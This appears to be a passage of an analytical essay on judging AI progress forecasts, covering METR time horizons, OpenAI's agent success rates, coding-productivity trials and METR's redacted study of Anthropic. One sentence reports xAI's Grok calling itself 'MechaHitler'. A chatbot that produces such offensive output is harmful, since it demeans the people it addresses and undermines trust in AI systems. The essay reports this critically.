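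By August the authors had come to see this as a weakness of time horizons as a measure. They wrote that it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite value would. They now give more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up coding, which are closer to what the scenario is about. But these estimates are harder for an outsider to check, because they depend partly on staff surveys and the authors' judgement, whereas METR's time horizon comes from a published procedure.

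### Claims too loose to fail

In February the authors judged that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. Some were reasonably specific, such as the prediction that companies would advertise AI assistants that could order a burrito in mid-2025, but that few people would use them much. OpenAI showed ChatGPT agent booking a trip when it launched the product in July 2025, and the product struggled to attract users.

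Other claims could hardly have failed. AI 2027 predicted that agents would be impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, and that many companies would still find ways to use them. Many different outcomes would fit that description. AI 2027 also predicted that OpenBrain would give its model a written specification of how to behave. Companies were already doing this when the scenario came out, and the authors admit that "this was an easy one". Predictions like these shouldn't count for much in a tally of successes.

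Exceptions in a footnote can also protect a claim from being proved wrong. AI 2027 predicted that AI systems in 2025 would no longer behave as bizarrely as some chatbots had in 2023 and 2024. Then Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote excluded incidents that users deliberately provoked, but this one was only partly provoked. The authors call it a potential counterexample and leave the matter open. They didn't add the exception afterwards, but the prediction was still too vague to settle the case.

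Some of the claims in AI 2027 were specific enough for its authors to check against events. AI 2027 put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but in February the authors thought the leading American company was at most two months ahead. In August they called the section on mid-2026 "more of a miss". That section has the Chinese government bringing the country's AI projects together and making the acquisition of computing power a high priority, which hadn't happened as far as they could tell. They also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the level of security described in the story. The estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was closer, since Epoch AI's index suggested a gap of about four months.

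Self-grading is a conflict of interest, but the authors don't appear to have abused it. They published their individual grades in a spreadsheet, chose the stricter average and were harder on the scenario than the outside reviewer who found it one month behind. The greater risk comes from choices that each look reasonable, such as dropping an old prediction or changing a measure. An independent grader with a fixed list of claims would reduce that risk, as would an averaging rule that the authors couldn't change.

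The forecasts for 2027 will need more careful wording than the original scenario had. Until August the authors hadn't agreed whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and some had assumed the dates didn't. They have now agreed that the forecasts apply only if development goes as fast as is technically possible. This is clearer, but if a company pauses for a few months in 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher appears, someone will have to decide whether the pause was long enough to void the forecast. Someone will also have to decide whether the company would rather keep its AI than its researchers, even if it never has to choose.

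## Whether test results confirm claims about real work

GPT-6 Astra's time horizon appears to be about 40 hours, so a forecast that some AI system would reach 16 hours by December 2026 has probably come true. METR's test measures success on self-contained tasks, mostly in software. Such a result therefore doesn't establish that AI can now do days of work on its own, although many people read it that way.

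The more often systems do well on a test but badly at work, the less a good test result supports a claim about real work. For example, if an AI agent can usually finish a two-day job at a software company without help, it will almost certainly reach 16 hours on METR's test, say with 95% probability. If the claim is false, the agent may still reach 16 hours because the test tasks are easier than the job. The likelihood ratio is 9.5 to 1 if the chance of that is 10%, but only 1.6 to 1 if the chance is 60%.

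Good test results have misled people before. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* says that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. It also argues that many readers of METR's first paper wrongly took it to confirm that AI would replace most workers within five years.

### What METR's tasks leave out

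The writer Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's results tell us almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace office workers. His first objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR's own paper supplies much of his evidence. It lists five ways in which its tasks differ from real ones:

- Software can score them automatically, so they leave little room for judgement.
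- They involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with.
- Few of them require careful use of a limited resource.
- A single mistake rarely ruins the attempt.
- The surroundings hardly change unless the AI system changes them.

Lee adds that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether somebody did it well.

Kwa and colleagues also scored their tasks for "messiness", using 16 features of difficult real work. None of the models they tested, the latest from early 2025, passed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. METR replies that success on the messier tasks was lower but had been rising at a similar rate. If so, the chart could accurately show the speed of progress while greatly overstating the length of the real jobs that AI can handle.

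Witkin's second objection is to the human completion times. For the 97 tasks that came from HCAST, METR's main collection of software tasks, the time horizon relied on 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. METR found the participants mainly through its employees' professional contacts. So few people per task, drawn from similar circles, can't represent software engineers in general. But if their times are too short or too long by a constant factor, the doubling time is unaffected.

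He also finds it bizarre that METR paid people by the hour, since they could earn more by working slowly. But the pay didn't simply reward slowness, because METR also paid bonuses for success and speed. By Witkin's description, everyone who succeeded got a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average completion time, and the fastest person got a further bonus of the full rate times that average. At $100 an hour and an average of four hours, somebody who succeeds in five hours earns $700 in total, while somebody who succeeds in three hours and is the fastest earns $900.

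His point about leaked answers is harder to dismiss. About a third of the HCAST tasks have public solutions, which AI models may have seen in training. If newer models had seen more of them than older ones, even the measured growth rate would be too high.

### Succeeding half the time

In May 2026, METR's estimate of Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 50% success caused alarm online. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability, which he considers the main weakness of this kind of AI. METR also publishes a time horizon at 80%, but he pointed out that there were no figures for 95% or 99%.

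The fitted curve shows how much this could matter. The example system from earlier had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and an 80% time horizon of 24 minutes. The same formula gives it a 99% time horizon of 35 seconds, but that number isn't trustworthy because the curve is poorly known at such high success rates. To show with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time at a given length, METR would need it to complete 299 independent tasks of that length without a failure. TH1.1 has 228 tasks across all lengths.

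Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on how long checking takes. If a person can check an agent's work on a 16-hour task in one hour and has to do the whole task when the agent fails, the expected time is 1 + 0.5 × 16 = 9 hours, which saves seven. If checking takes eight hours, the agent saves nothing. METR's test doesn't measure checking time, because software does the checking.

Marcus also objected that the chart covers only software. He said he had a strong intuition that Mythos would score under 20% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of online jobs that an AI system can do. A forecast like this is a better way to challenge a test result than calling it unrealistic, because another test could prove him wrong.

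### How OpenAI's agents do on research tasks

AI companies can observe their agents at work. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed the tasks OpenAI's researchers gave them.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Unlike METR, OpenAI used tasks that nobody had designed for a test, and it estimated how long they would take a person instead of timing anyone. In the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

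The September figures also counted tasks in which a person stepped in. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one intervention. The November figures count only success without intervention and use an updated method, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Comparing a September figure with a November one is therefore not a reliable way to measure progress.

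Agents' success rates varied widely by type of task. Between August and October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports 29% for creating environments in which to train and test models, and 25% for code that runs finished models.

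A change in the mix of tasks can therefore look like progress. If 10% of tasks were monitoring and the rest were code for running models, these rates would give an overall success rate of 30%. If monitoring rose to 40% of tasks, overall success would rise to 47% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate.

The bias could also go the other way if researchers began to delegate harder work, because the success rates would then understate how much the agents had improved. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) reported a shift of this kind among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. The share who had given it at least one task estimated at more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026.

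OpenAI also set itself the goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and announced that month that its measurements showed it had succeeded. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition sets no success rate and does not require the system to work alone for days. The announcement is therefore compatible with a result from a month later, when agents working without intervention were completing about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks.

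### The gap in level

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam converts the companies' data into time horizons at 80% reliability. He gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Estimates based on tests are roughly 9 hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and 6 hours for Google (41 times as long). He concludes that the well-known charts are "badly misleading" about what AI can do now.

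For his OpenAI figure, he raised the success rates because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes break. Without this adjustment, the gap would be even larger. However, the 9 hours comes from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, not from a direct measurement by METR. The range given earlier for Astra's 80% time horizon was 3.7 to 10 hours, and using 3.7 hours would reduce the gap from 33 times to 14 times.

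A much larger uncertainty is whose time the estimates refer to. METR times people who are new to a project, and in a small comparison it ran, these newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff. OpenAI describes the length of a task only as the estimated time a human would take. If it means one of its own researchers, who already knows the code, much of the gap comes from timing people with different familiarity with the code. Dividing the 33-fold gap by 5 leaves a 6.6-fold gap, and dividing it by 18 leaves a 1.8-fold gap. If the gap is really 14-fold, the larger correction would remove it.

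Naam mentions this problem but says the difference is at most tenfold, which would still leave a factor of three or four. He also credits *AI 2027* with warning that test times and real times might differ greatly.

The correction explains some of the gap, but METR's hours still don't suit every purpose. A company deciding how much of its staff's work an agent can take over needs to know how long that work takes its staff, not a newcomer. The 40-hour figure could easily mislead that company, even if METR measured it perfectly.

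### The gap in growth

A constant gap would only push the forecast dates back by about 18 months, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings at 3.6 months each. Naam's claim that the gap is widening is therefore more important. Naam bases it on OpenAI's 80% time horizon, which grew far more slowly between June and October than predicted in the charts.

If the differences between expert and contractor times stay the same from month to month, they can't explain slower growth. In OpenAI's table, agents succeeded at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, up from 23% of tasks half as long in March. So the length of task they could handle at this level of success more than doubled in seven months.

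Fitting METR's type of curve to the two bands, using each band's geometric midpoint, gives a 50% time horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 133 minutes in October, or one doubling every five months. METR's best measured time horizon doubled about every four months over roughly the same period, so progress on real work was somewhat slower than progress on the test.

At 80%, the same curves give 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which would mean one doubling every 19 months. (The match with Naam's 16 minutes is a coincidence, since he used more data and adjusted them.) But the result is very sensitive to the kind of adjustment he made. If a share q of the tasks is impossible for anyone, then

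observed success rate = (1 − q) × success rate on possible tasks

If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent will score only 80%. The table shows how the answer changes with q, which is assumed to be the same in both months.

| Impossible tasks | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time at 80% | Doubling time at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 5.0 months |
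| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months | 4.4 months |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months | 3.9 months |

Two bands of long tasks are a poor basis for estimating an 80% time horizon. Naam had more of OpenAI's data and reports that uncertainty about his adjustment makes little difference. His evidence that the gap is large is much firmer than his evidence that it is growing, because the growth he measured covers only four months and could be distorted by changes in what researchers delegate.

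Forecasts depend on the doubling time. Five doublings would take about eight years at one every 19 months, but two and a half years at one every six months.

### Tasks that need judgement

Models may also perform differently on tests than at real work because of how companies train them. Newsroom America, relaying an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction.

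The exercises METR reported in November involved work of this kind. Models designed no useful tests of AI and were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results, but said much more work was needed.

Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. In judgement tasks, people decide whether the work is good. This avoids some of Witkin's objections but makes forecasts harder to resolve, since experts may disagree and their standards may change. A test also can't show progress if every model scores zero or every model passes. A forecast that METR's staff would find at least one AI-designed test useful by the end of 2027 would be easy to check, but if it came true, it would show only that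 AI had passed a low threshold.

OpenAI's researchers similarly credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Some researchers working on the first stage of training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One said that his main idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

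### Whether AI makes developers faster

A randomized trial can measure AI's effect on real work without estimating a time horizon. *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think* (Marcus, 2025) summarizes one that METR ran in the first half of 2025. Experienced programmers completed 245 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of about five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI.

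In one trial, programmers who knew their code well took 19% longer when they could use AI tools. There were only 16 of them, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, as IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* explains. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, which means it passed half of METR's one-hour tasks, yet it was probably slowing these programmers down.

Both results can be right, because the people in the trial knew their projects far better than METR's contractors knew the test tasks, and they had to correct the AI's work until it met their projects' standards. METR expected AI to help more on smaller projects or with less experienced programmers, and it called the result a snapshot of early 2025. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told IBM that time saved is only one aspect of productivity.

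The trial is now a poor guide to how much AI helps, because models have improved so much. In a February 2026 update, METR reported new data that pointed towards a speed-up. But many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, so the tasks they submitted were no longer a fair sample. METR has also explored estimating the time saved from records of what coding agents did. Those records don't show how long the work would have taken without AI, so somebody has to estimate it.

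The more lasting result is that the programmers misjudged how AI affected their speed. Before the trial, they expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had reduced it by 20%. If a task took 100 minutes without AI, it took 119 minutes with AI and they believed it had taken 80, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

AI companies often use staff surveys as evidence, but there are reasons to be careful with them. In a review of a risk report by Anthropic, METR (2026) found that a survey on the use of AI provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the wording and its own earlier research on how badly people answer such questions. At OpenAI, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. This shows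 that they value the model highly, but it doesn't measure how much the model speeds up research.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR estimates, with wide uncertainty, that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before. The estimate comes from Anthropic's index of test scores. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, saw unpublished test results and data on training, and held about 15 interviews.

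The 1.9 figure is a test result. METR describes it as a rate of improvement on well-specified tasks and acknowledges that it may exaggerate the real gain, because the index uses tasks that are easy to verify. The study also contains evidence about real work, since METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but METR found that AI mainly assists human researchers. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's caution that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. The study therefore supports a claim about how much AI helps researchers but does little to show that AI can replace them.

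Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. The two figures needn't conflict. If AI speeds up half of the necessary work 12-fold and the other half not at all, overall speed rises by a factor of

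1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

which is close to METR's estimate. This is only an illustration, because nobody outside the company knows what share of the work AI speeds up.

Outsiders also can't check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the roughly 100-page report. Their agreement allowed METR to say what kind of access it had, that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material, but not to publish the material itself. Anthropic was concerned that the details might help other companies develop AI faster, which is a legitimate concern. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but thinks a redacted report was better than none. He suggests that the US Congress demand the full version.

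Even an honest and careful report is weaker evidence when nobody else can examine the data. Suppose METR would have a 60% chance of reporting a doubling if the doubling were real and a 10% chance if it weren't. The report then favours a real doubling by 6 to 1. Now suppose a reader also thinks there is a 20% chance of a flaw in the hidden data that would have produced the same report either way. The ratio falls to

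(0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 2.4

METR's staff, who saw the data, can reasonably be more confident than that, and so can a reader who trusts METR more. But two people who disagree about how far to trust METR have no way to settle their disagreement, whereas Nguyen and Fithian were able to reanalyse METR's time-horizon data and found a weakness in the curve.

OpenAI's success rates have a milder form of the same problem. Naam praises OpenAI for publishing far more than Anthropic, and he was able to make his own calculation from OpenAI's figures. Outsiders still can't look at the individual tasks or test how often the classifier was wrong.

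A public forecast could be settled if it named METR's conclusion as its source, but the wording would matter. A forecast that progress at Anthropic would be "at least twice as fast" by October 2026 fails on the index figure of 1.9 but arguably succeeds on METR's summary, "around twice the rate". Either way, it would be a forecast of what METR reports after Anthropic's redactions. Anyone who wanted to know whether AI had doubled the pace of research would still have to decide how much to trust the report.
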